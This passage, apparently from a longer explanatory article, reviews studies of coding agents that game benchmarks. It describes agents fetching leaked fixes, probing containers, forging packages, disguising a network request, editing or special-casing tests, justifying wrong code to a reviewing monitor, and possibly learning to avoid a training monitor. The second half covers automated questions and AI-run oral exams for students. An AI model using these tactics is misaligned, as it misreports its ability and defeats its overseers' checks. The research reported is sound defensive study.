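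The sealed scores are also inexact measures of ability. A package registry may offer a newer release that contains the fix, which would make the sealed score too high. Blocking the web also keeps agents from reading ordinary documentation, which would make it too low. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for the fix more often when told to work without stopping.

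### Four places to find a fix

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, divide shortcuts by where the answer comes from:

- **Upstream**: the agent downloads code, discussions or releases from the original project.
- **Local Git**: it searches the copied history for later commits.
- **Memory**: it writes code that it claims to remember from the original project.
- **Other**: it searches the disk for a newer copy of the code, for instance.

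The NVIDIA researchers gave three open models the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times each, after removing all later commits from the containers. Three language models read every action log and voted on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and whether the shortcut had worked. In some runs, the researchers also used the prompt to tell the agent to write its own solution, list forbidden sources, and warn that any solution written with outside help would be discarded even if correct.

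In this table, the first number is the share of runs that solved the task, and the second is the share in which the agent attempted a shortcut:

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt, network open | 80.6% / 60.7% | 87.7% / 84.7% | 89.6% / 90.1% |
| Usual prompt, network blocked | 71.2% / 58.7% | 75.1% / 83.3% | 76.9% / 91.0% |
| Prohibition, network open | 73.4% / 14.2% | 75.3% / 9.8% | 76.9% / 13.8% |

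Blocking the network hardly reduced the attempts to find the answer, but it made most of them fail. Prohibiting such attempts prevented most of them, even with the network open. Each model scored nearly the same under either measure, 7 to 13 points below its original score, which is good evidence that the original scores were inflated by about that much.

No search of the cleaned history succeeded. But even with the network blocked, the judges found that agents had successfully used remembered code in 23% to 34% of runs, which no container can prevent. The prohibition reduced this to between 4% and 9%, although it is unclear how well a model can distinguish remembering a solution from working one out.

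### Searching where there is nothing to find

Gui tested what agents do when every known leak is closed. The 20 tasks came from a private collection and covered three large projects: ten were from the Linux kernel, five from FFmpeg (video software) and five from LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers). Gui removed all later commits, including the leftovers in Git's storage, and blocked the network. The agents could read files but not change them, and had to propose a solution. Nine models attempted each task three times, for a total of 540 runs.

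Gui sorts the agents' searches by how far they go beyond what an engineer would normally look at:

- **Low severity**: looking for later commits on the project's branches, or trying to fetch the fix from the internet.
- **High severity**: searching Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to.
- **Critical severity**: searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the container.

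Listing the full history with a routine command doesn't count, and neither does writing a fix from memory. Ludwig and colleagues do count remembered code, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

Nearly every model searched for the answer on some tasks. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at an old commit and that the fix might still be in the repository. It looked through the branches, Git's storage and the disk, and tried to reach the internet. When all of this failed, it planned its own fix. On another task, GLM-5.3 Flash thought it remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it, then tried again to confirm that the network was blocked.

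MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one suspicious search on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 did so on one. Gui considers Kimi K2.7's search more likely to be ordinary engineering.

No model searched for the answer on two simple tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for an image format. Gui measured difficulty by the standard deviation of scores across repeated attempts. Seven of the eight models other than Claude Opus 4.8 searched on an LLVM task with a standard deviation of 1.025. Six searched on a task at 0.845, three on one at 0.796 and two on one at 0.698. Gui concludes that difficulty triggers the searching. However, the tasks with the most varied scores may not be the hardest, because a task that every attempt fails has a standard deviation of zero, just like one that every attempt solves.

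These results show only attempted cheating, because the container held nothing to find. The published tables also combine the three runs, so a model that searched once looks the same as one that searched every time. Gui's software was built around Anthropic's programming interface and could not run the GPT models. The study also left out the Qwen models.

Some of the searches may have been legitimate attempts to solve the task. All eight models looked through the installed packages on a task about a build failure, and Gui accepts that this was probably part of solving it. Gui makes no such exception for a task about a package that fails to meet a dependency, though some models looked at package information there too. Listing the system's header files also counts as critical, even though a programmer might do it to see which functions are available. The reasoning in the logs shows what the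 DeepSeek and GLM agents were looking for, but a command alone often isn't enough to tell why an agent ran it.

### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.8 made only one flagged search in Gui's study, the harmless one on the build failure. Gui takes this to mean that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's results contradict that, because the same model copied the fix in 63% of its successes.

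The blocked network can't explain the difference, since Gui counts failed attempts to use it. The instructions may explain some of it, because Gui's agents were only allowed to plan, and Jain found that prompts affect how often agents look for the fix. Jain's figures also come from the model's maximum effort setting and from well-known public tasks. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time with Opus 4.8, so the cause is unknown. The newer Opus 5 still contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) when Dan and colleagues left the network open.

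### Where the habit comes from

Gui believes that models learned this shortcut during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If the training tasks leak their answers, searching for them earns a reward, and the model may keep searching even when there is nothing to find. Different models also used similar sequences of commands, which fits this view. But Gui did not examine how any of the nine models had been trained.

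Evidence from other training runs makes the explanation plausible. Poolside saw its model's score jump during this kind of training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that a model could keep passing its tests late in training while the share of passes achieved without a shortcut fell sharply. NIST, the American standards agency, warns evaluators that models may have had chances to learn such strategies during training.

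A simpler explanation, which could also be partly true, is that many of the agents treated looking up an existing fix as allowed. Engineers who fix a bug in an old copy of a program often check whether somebody has already fixed it, and a good assistant should do the same. Ludwig and colleagues' usual prompt neither allowed nor forbade this, and attempts fell sharply once the prompt ruled it out. But a clear instruction could also suppress a habit learned in training, so the drop doesn't settle the question.

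### Satisfying the tests instead of the task

An agent that can see the tests can also write code that passes them without doing what the task asks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing tests so that they contradict the task description. For example, if the description asks for a function that doubles a number, a changed test might expect 2 to become 5. The prompt tells the agent to follow the description and stop if a test is wrong. Any program that passes therefore violates the description, and the share of passes is the cheating rate.

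The rates varied with the setting. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks adapted from SWE-bench in which one expected value in the tests was wrong, but on only 2.9% of similar tasks adapted from programming contests. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as checking for a particular test or creating a value that compares as equal to anything. These models dated from 2025, so the rates may not apply to those in use in October 2026.

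Zhong and colleagues tried several defences:

- **Clearer instructions.** On contest tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with a strict one. On the corresponding SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt only lowered it from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** Letting the agent stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's rate on those SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
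- **Restricted access.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but not from using other tricks.

The second result is that some agents cheat less if they have an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use a different measure for larger projects. Agents build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. They can see tests of individual features, while held-out tests combine the same features. The "reward hacking gap" is

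Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

An agent that passes all 60 visible tests but only 54 of the 90 held-out tests has a gap of 40 percentage points between its two pass rates (100% − 60%).

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large, averaging 43 to 48 points for Claude Code. The worst gaps also grew with project size. For every tenfold increase in code, the gap that only one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 points. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap. The most blatant case was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the visible test programs in a table and returned stored answers, much as some students in Lübeck had done on a smaller scale.

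The gap can reflect honest mistakes as well as reward hacking. An agent that honestly builds two features but fails to make them work together has the same gap as one that memorises answers. This may explain why the two benchmarks seem to disagree. In *SpecBench*, weaker models have larger gaps, while Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheat more. Weaker models probably make more honest mistakes when they combine features, and stronger ones are better at finding a way past an impossible test. Whatever causes the gap, it still shows developers that passing visible tests doesn't mean the program works.

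### Graders that trust the submission

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that uses a coding agent to search benchmarks for such weaknesses. It audited ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified (a human-checked subset of SWE-bench), SWE-Bench Pro and several for web browsing and computer use. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

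In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was that the agent and the grader shared an environment or that the grader accepted results the submission could alter. In SWE-bench, for instance, the submitted files share a container with the program that reports the test results, so they can change what it reports even if the tests are sound. Kratzke found a small version of this problem in Lübeck, where a submission could send output to the component that recorded the grade.

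BenchJack was designed to find ways to cheat, so its results show that a benchmark is vulnerable, but not that ordinary agents exploit it. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent fix each flaw, and almost all the original tricks stopped working. But a second BenchJack scan found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repairs, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two of them. The other benchmarks need to be redesigned to separate the agent from the grader.

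### Reading the action log

A patch that an agent copied can be identical to one it wrote, so tests can't distinguish them. The agent's action log often shows whether it copied the patch. Language models can read thousands of these logs, but they detect some kinds of shortcuts better than others.

Two members of Ludwig's team checked 400 logs of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by hand. With the usual prompt and an open network, they agreed with the language models in 93% of cases on whether a shortcut had succeeded. With the network blocked, agreement fell to 70%. Downloads appear in the log, but the only trace of remembered code may be a remark in the model's reasoning.

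The language models also missed attempts after the prohibition. With the network open, the two readers found attempts in 33% of the logs they checked, and the language models found them in 21%. The sample favoured tasks with mixed results, so neither percentage applies to the whole benchmark. By the readers' count, the prohibition still reduced attempts from 91% to 33%, a smaller improvement than by the language models' count.

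Agents that cheat on tests can be harder to catch. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read logs of known cheating. The models detected 86% to 89% of the cases on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case that a Claude model accepted as legitimate, the agent had justified the wrong behaviour as necessary for compatibility with older versions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and that held-out tests added little. Their tasks also came from programming contests, so this is consistent with the higher detection rates Zhong and colleagues found on contest problems.

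The Qwen Team reviews logs during training to keep models from learning shortcuts. A monitor compares each log with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix, and reduces the reward if it finds a match. After each stage of training, another agent reads a sample of logs and adds new tricks to the list. The team had already removed later commits and blocked the network for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, runs in which the agent retrieved material from a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs.

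Training with the monitor reduced passes that used a shortcut from 28.57% of runs to 0.56%, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, and raised passes without one from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so an evaluator who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated. These figures count a run as clean if the monitor found nothing. Since the training also rewarded the model for not triggering the monitor, the model may have learned to avoid detection in some cases. A check by people or a different monitor would show how often.

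### A repaired benchmark

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, combined several of these defences when they revised SWE-Bench Pro. The containers have no later repository history. While an agent works, it can connect only to the model that runs it. The grader then applies the agent's patch to a fresh container and runs the tests there, so changes outside the patch have no effect.

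The fresh container was necessary because some agents built fake packages when they couldn't download the real ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling each forged a version of a package. All these attempts passed in the agent's own container and failed in the fresh one. In another run, Gemini disguised a download request as a message to its own model, but the network filter also blocked that.

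The revision also addressed tasks that were unfair to honest agents. Of the 731 tasks, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 and discarded 89. One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. Two agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample", so an evaluator who saw only the failed test would have blamed the agents.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that automatic audits had flagged. They were not allowed to change a test to fit the instructions. A change to the instructions went ahead only if another engineer, who had not seen the original solution, wrote a passing solution from the new text alone.

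On the remaining 642 tasks, Opus 5 solved 99.4% and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. On the 51 hardest tasks, the systems solved between 52.9% and 98.0%. Many tasks had previously rejected correct solutions, so the high scores don't mean that agents found a new way to cheat. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

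The clean container will accept a fake package that an agent puts inside the patch itself, so Dan and colleagues also search the patches and logs for signs of forgery. Some of the 99.4% may also come from memory, because the fixes were public before the models were trained.

New tasks are the best defence against memorised answers, because no fix has been published. Ludwig and colleagues also tested their three models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that its builders describe as original. With the usual prompt and an open network, agents still attempted shortcuts in 56% to 89% of runs, but solved the task with one in only 3% to 8%, compared with 36% to 72% on SWE-bench Multilingual. New tasks lose this advantage once their solutions appear online. Jain prefers tasks from private repositories for this reason, but other researchers can't check whether those tasks are fair.

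## Asking submitters to explain and change their own code

Even on a brand-new task, hidden tests show only that a program works. Instructors also want to know whether the student understands it, and to find out, someone has to question the student.

Many students on the Brazilian course with the 100,000-line target doubted that they could answer such questions. *Is This Code Mine?* includes a survey of 33 of the 36 students who handed in the assignment. Of these, 58% said that they could not explain any part of the code to a colleague, 61% that they did not know where each feature was, and 55% that they could not modify the code without the agent. The median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it.

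The first figure is the share of students who disagreed with a statement that they could explain any part of the code. A student who understood every file but one would have had reason to disagree, so the figure may be less dramatic than it sounds.

The survey also measured what students believed they knew rather than what they actually knew. Their answers about knowing the code correlated more strongly with confidence in their own programming (0.60) than with how much of the agent's code they had read (0.35). For the 15 students whose commits declared who wrote the code, the share they credited to themselves in the survey had no relation to those declarations. Because students were answering their own instructor and had reason to look competent, their admissions of ignorance are more believable than their claims of knowledge.

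Commit counts would not have identified who knew the code either. In the 14 pairs where the researchers could compare partners by commit count, the partner with more commits usually felt more strongly that the code was theirs, but did not report knowing it significantly better. Pinto and colleagues plan to compare students' answers with their performance in individual oral defences later in the course.

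### Questions made from a student's own program

Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) proposed in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* that an autograder should question students about a program once it has passed its tests. Researchers call such questions "questions about learners' code". Software analyses the submission and fills in question templates with facts about the program's structure or what happens when it runs (*Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, 2024).

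Take an invented function that asks a librarian how many days late a book is, and keeps asking until it gets a whole number:

```
1  def read_days():
2      while True:
3          text = input("Days late: ")
4          try:
5              return int(text)
6          except ValueError:
7              print("Please type a number")
```

If the librarian types "ten", line 5 can't convert it to a number, so the program jumps to line 6, prints the message and prompts for input again. The question generator finds the "except" block on line 6 and its matching "try" block. It can then produce the question "From which line can the program jump to line 6?", with line 5 as the right answer and lines 3 and 4 as wrong ones. It can also produce questions about which words in a list are variable names ("text" is, "print" and "while" are not) and what line 3 is for (accepting new data).

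In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) asked 291 engineering students at Aalto University in Finland these three kinds of question. The students were taking their second programming course and had just written a short program to average rainfall figures. All but 13 had passed every test, yet 27% of the 291 got at least one question about their own program wrong.

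| Question | Wrong answers | Median course points if right | Median course points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names? | 42 of 291 | 5,272 | 5,604 |
| From which line can the program jump to this one? | 36 of 243 | 5,366 | 4,228 |
| What is this line for? | 10 of 291 | 5,348 | 3,941 |

The differences for the second and third questions are statistically significant, though the third is based on only ten wrong answers. But both are too small to predict much about an individual student. If you picked one student who got the second question wrong and one who got it right, the one who got it wrong would have fewer course points about 63% of the time.

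A wrong answer is also poor evidence of copying, because it can also come from carelessness or shaky knowledge. These students answered in spring 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and a course that treated any wrong answer as proof of copying would have accused 79 of them. On the second question, 33 of the 36 wrong answers named the "try" line, which was usually one line above the right one. Someone who wrote the program but only vaguely understood how Python handles errors could easily make that mistake.

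Other studies found similar or larger gaps. *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) reports that a third of students in an introductory course struggled to answer questions about their own code in their own words. Correct answers were more strongly associated with later success and with staying on the course than submitting a correct program was. The paper also cites a study of Java programs in which students correctly answered over 80% of questions about a program's structure, but fewer than half of those about what happens when it runs.

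*AutoMCQ* (2025) describes a tool that has a language model write the questions instead of using templates. The model can get a question or its answer wrong, so the tool warns students and lets them report mistakes, and the course uses the questions only for practice. However the questions are generated, students who answer them at home can ask a chatbot or a friend.

### Oral examinations in large courses

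An oral examiner can follow up on a vague answer, but this takes time. The most consistent objection to oral assessment at a workshop of computing teachers was that it is hard to scale, according to *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026). In *Experiences with Remote Examination Formats in Light of GPT-4* (2023), a 20-minute interview took about 30 minutes of staff time per student, and a written home exam became more efficient than interviews at around 40 students.

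To save staff time, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) had a language model examine the 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Their paper, *Explain Your Code*, cites a larger trial by Ellis and colleagues, in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. That trial took about 180 staff hours, or 17 minutes per student.

The course set three programming exercises and allowed AI assistance. After submitting, each student sat at a locked-down computer for 16 minutes and typed answers to three questions about their own code, which stayed visible on the screen. Sarne and colleagues call this an oral exam because the student defends the work in a dialogue. The examiner based its questions on topics that staff had checked, but worded them to refer to specific lines of the student's program. A good answer led to a harder question. One student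 had to say what the function "reset_data" clears and why the program needs to clear it before each run. The student named the three values, described what would go wrong without the reset, and scored 4 out of 5.

Two more copies of the model graded each submission. One scored the transcript without direct access to the code, and the other scored the code without seeing the transcript. The oral score counted for 75% of the grade and code quality for 25%.

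The oral exam distinguished between students whose automated test scores were nearly the same. On the second exercise, the median test score was 100, and all but one of the 162 students examined scored at least 90. Their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93, with a median of 81. A course that replaced the tests with this exam could therefore expect lower and more varied grades.

On the third exercise, oral scores correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades across their degree, while code quality scores barely correlated with them. This suggests that the oral exam measures something academic, though that may partly be general ability or skill at writing explanations. Students who typed more got higher scores, and controlling for length reduced the correlation to 0.35.

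### How far to trust one exam

No human examiner graded the same students, so we don't know whether a person would have given similar marks. The model's own marks varied little. Sarne and colleagues had it regrade 50 transcripts five times each, and 241 of the 250 new scores were within five points of the original.

A student's scores in two different exams varied much more, with a correlation of only 0.31. Human examiners did about as badly in Ellis and colleagues' trial, where the figure was 0.34. Some of the variation at Bar-Ilan must be real, because the two exams covered different exercises and a student may understand one better than the other. In the worst case, all of it is chance. If one exam correlates with another at r, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two sets of k exams:

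k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.31, averaging two exams raises the correlation to about 0.47, and reaching 0.8 would take about nine exams. If a student does badly, a course should therefore give them a second exam before drawing serious conclusions.

Staff upheld 16 of the students' 23 appeals, including all five that contested the oral score. Some students who didn't appeal may also have had wrong grades. Thirteen appeals arose from one error by the model that graded the code. Staff had supplied a faulty file with the third exercise, and the model counted it as the students' error in 148 of 216 reviews. The course corrected the grades of everyone affected. A careless teaching assistant could make the same mistake but would probably affect only their own share of the class.

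*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes spoken exams at New York University that three different models graded. The exams covered students' projects and a case study, but the examiner did not read any code. In the first class of 36 students, the three models gave identical scores on 29% of ratings. After reading one another's assessments, they agreed on 74%. This increase is not strong evidence of accuracy, because the models may simply have moved towards one another. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge this risk, though they think the models' written arguments show genuine revision.

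The AI exams at Bar-Ilan were cheap to run, with the model costing at most $1.37 per exam on average. Staff spent a little over 50 hours running the system, checking topics and reviewing recordings. That is about 13 minutes per student, slightly less than Ellis and colleagues' 17 minutes, but Bar-Ilan students typically got two 16-minute exams, while Ellis and colleagues' students got two five-minute ones. A human examiner would have needed about 146 hours for the Bar-Ilan questioning alone. Building the system took about 80 more hours, which a course would not have to repeat every year.

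### Anxiety, language and memory

Oral exams can be unfair to students who know their code. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) mentions two common worries, examiner bias and stress for students who are anxious about personal confrontation. The stress may lessen with practice. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites courses with hundreds of students in which stress fell after the first oral exam. At Bar-Ilan, students who took the AI exam on the first exercise rated it lower afterwards than they had expected to. Ratings rose after the third exercise, though the students who answered the later surveys had above-average oral scores and had just received them. Sarne and colleagues suggest an ungraded practice exam, which seems worth the small effort.

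The examiner ends the exam without a grade if a student writes that they are panicking. No student did so in 546 exams, but the examiner can't detect panic that a student doesn't mention.

Typing gives students time to rephrase an answer and spares them from speaking in a second language. Students could also choose between Hebrew and English. But typing disadvantages slow typists, and time ran out in 47 of the 461 exams in the main analysis, nearly always while the student was still writing. Students entitled to extra time got three more minutes, which may not be enough for someone who uses a screen reader or finds typing painful. These students may need a different format. Asking fewer questions also helps. The instructor in *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers* (2024) found that four questions in ten minutes left no time to explore an answer.

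Students who wrote their own code may also have forgotten details by the exam. The Bar-Ilan examiner had instructions not to mark students down much for forgetting a variable name, and the code was on the screen. Students could book an exam up to three weeks after the booking window opened, and some took it even later. On the second exercise, students who took the exam later scored slightly lower. Forgetting could explain this, but weaker students may also have put off the exam.

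### Rehearsed answers and live changes

A student can have a chatbot explain the program before the exam and memorise the explanation. This is less likely to work if the examiner asks how the program would behave with a changed input or condition, because the student has to work out something the explanation probably didn't cover. The Bar-Ilan examiner asked such questions. Students who took that exam later did not score higher overall, so there is no sign that leaked questions helped them.

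Participants in the *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* workshop discussed having students modify their own homework during the exam. An examiner could ask the student to make the invented function reject negative numbers. The student would have to add code that checks the converted number and prompts for another if it is below zero. Staff could then test the new version, so the mark would depend less on how well the student talks. The Bar-Ilan exam asked students to predict the effect of a change but not to make one, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

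Neither format works if the student can consult a chatbot during the exam. Bar-Ilan used a dedicated room with locked-down computers and two cameras, but no invigilator. The instructor watched about five minutes of each recorded hour and found no violations, but would usually have missed a quick look at a phone. At New York University, students took the exam on their own and recorded themselves with a webcam.

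### Understanding code that someone else wrote

A student who explains a program well and changes it correctly understands it, but may not have written it. One student at Bar-Ilan submitted code with strong signs of AI generation, then explained a chain of six linked commands step by step and scored 92. The course allowed AI, so this was the right result, but the same check would have missed a violation in a course that banned it. A hackathon team could also pass by carefully studying a project it had stolen.

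Sarne and colleagues therefore recorded authorship separately from understanding. The examiner rated whether students mentioned details that only someone who had worked on the code would know. The system combined these ratings with an assessment of the code's style. The researchers did not validate the style assessment as an AI detector. The system could not establish authorship in 19 of 461 exams. Staff looked at these cases, but none of the ratings affected a grade.

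In one of these cases, the student couldn't explain a command in a loop of their program and said they hadn't written that line. The student still received an oral score of 69 because their other answers also counted. A course that wants every student to understand what they submit would need a minimum standard for basic questions as well as an average.

Coding agents can also explain their work, but their explanations deserve less weight. A language model can describe any code in its prompt, whoever wrote it, so a fluent explanation isn't evidence of where the code came from or whether the student understands it. The explanation may also be unsound, as was the compatibility excuse that misled a reviewing model in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. A reviewer can still check an agent's explanation by asking the agent to predict what the program will do with a new input, then running the program.
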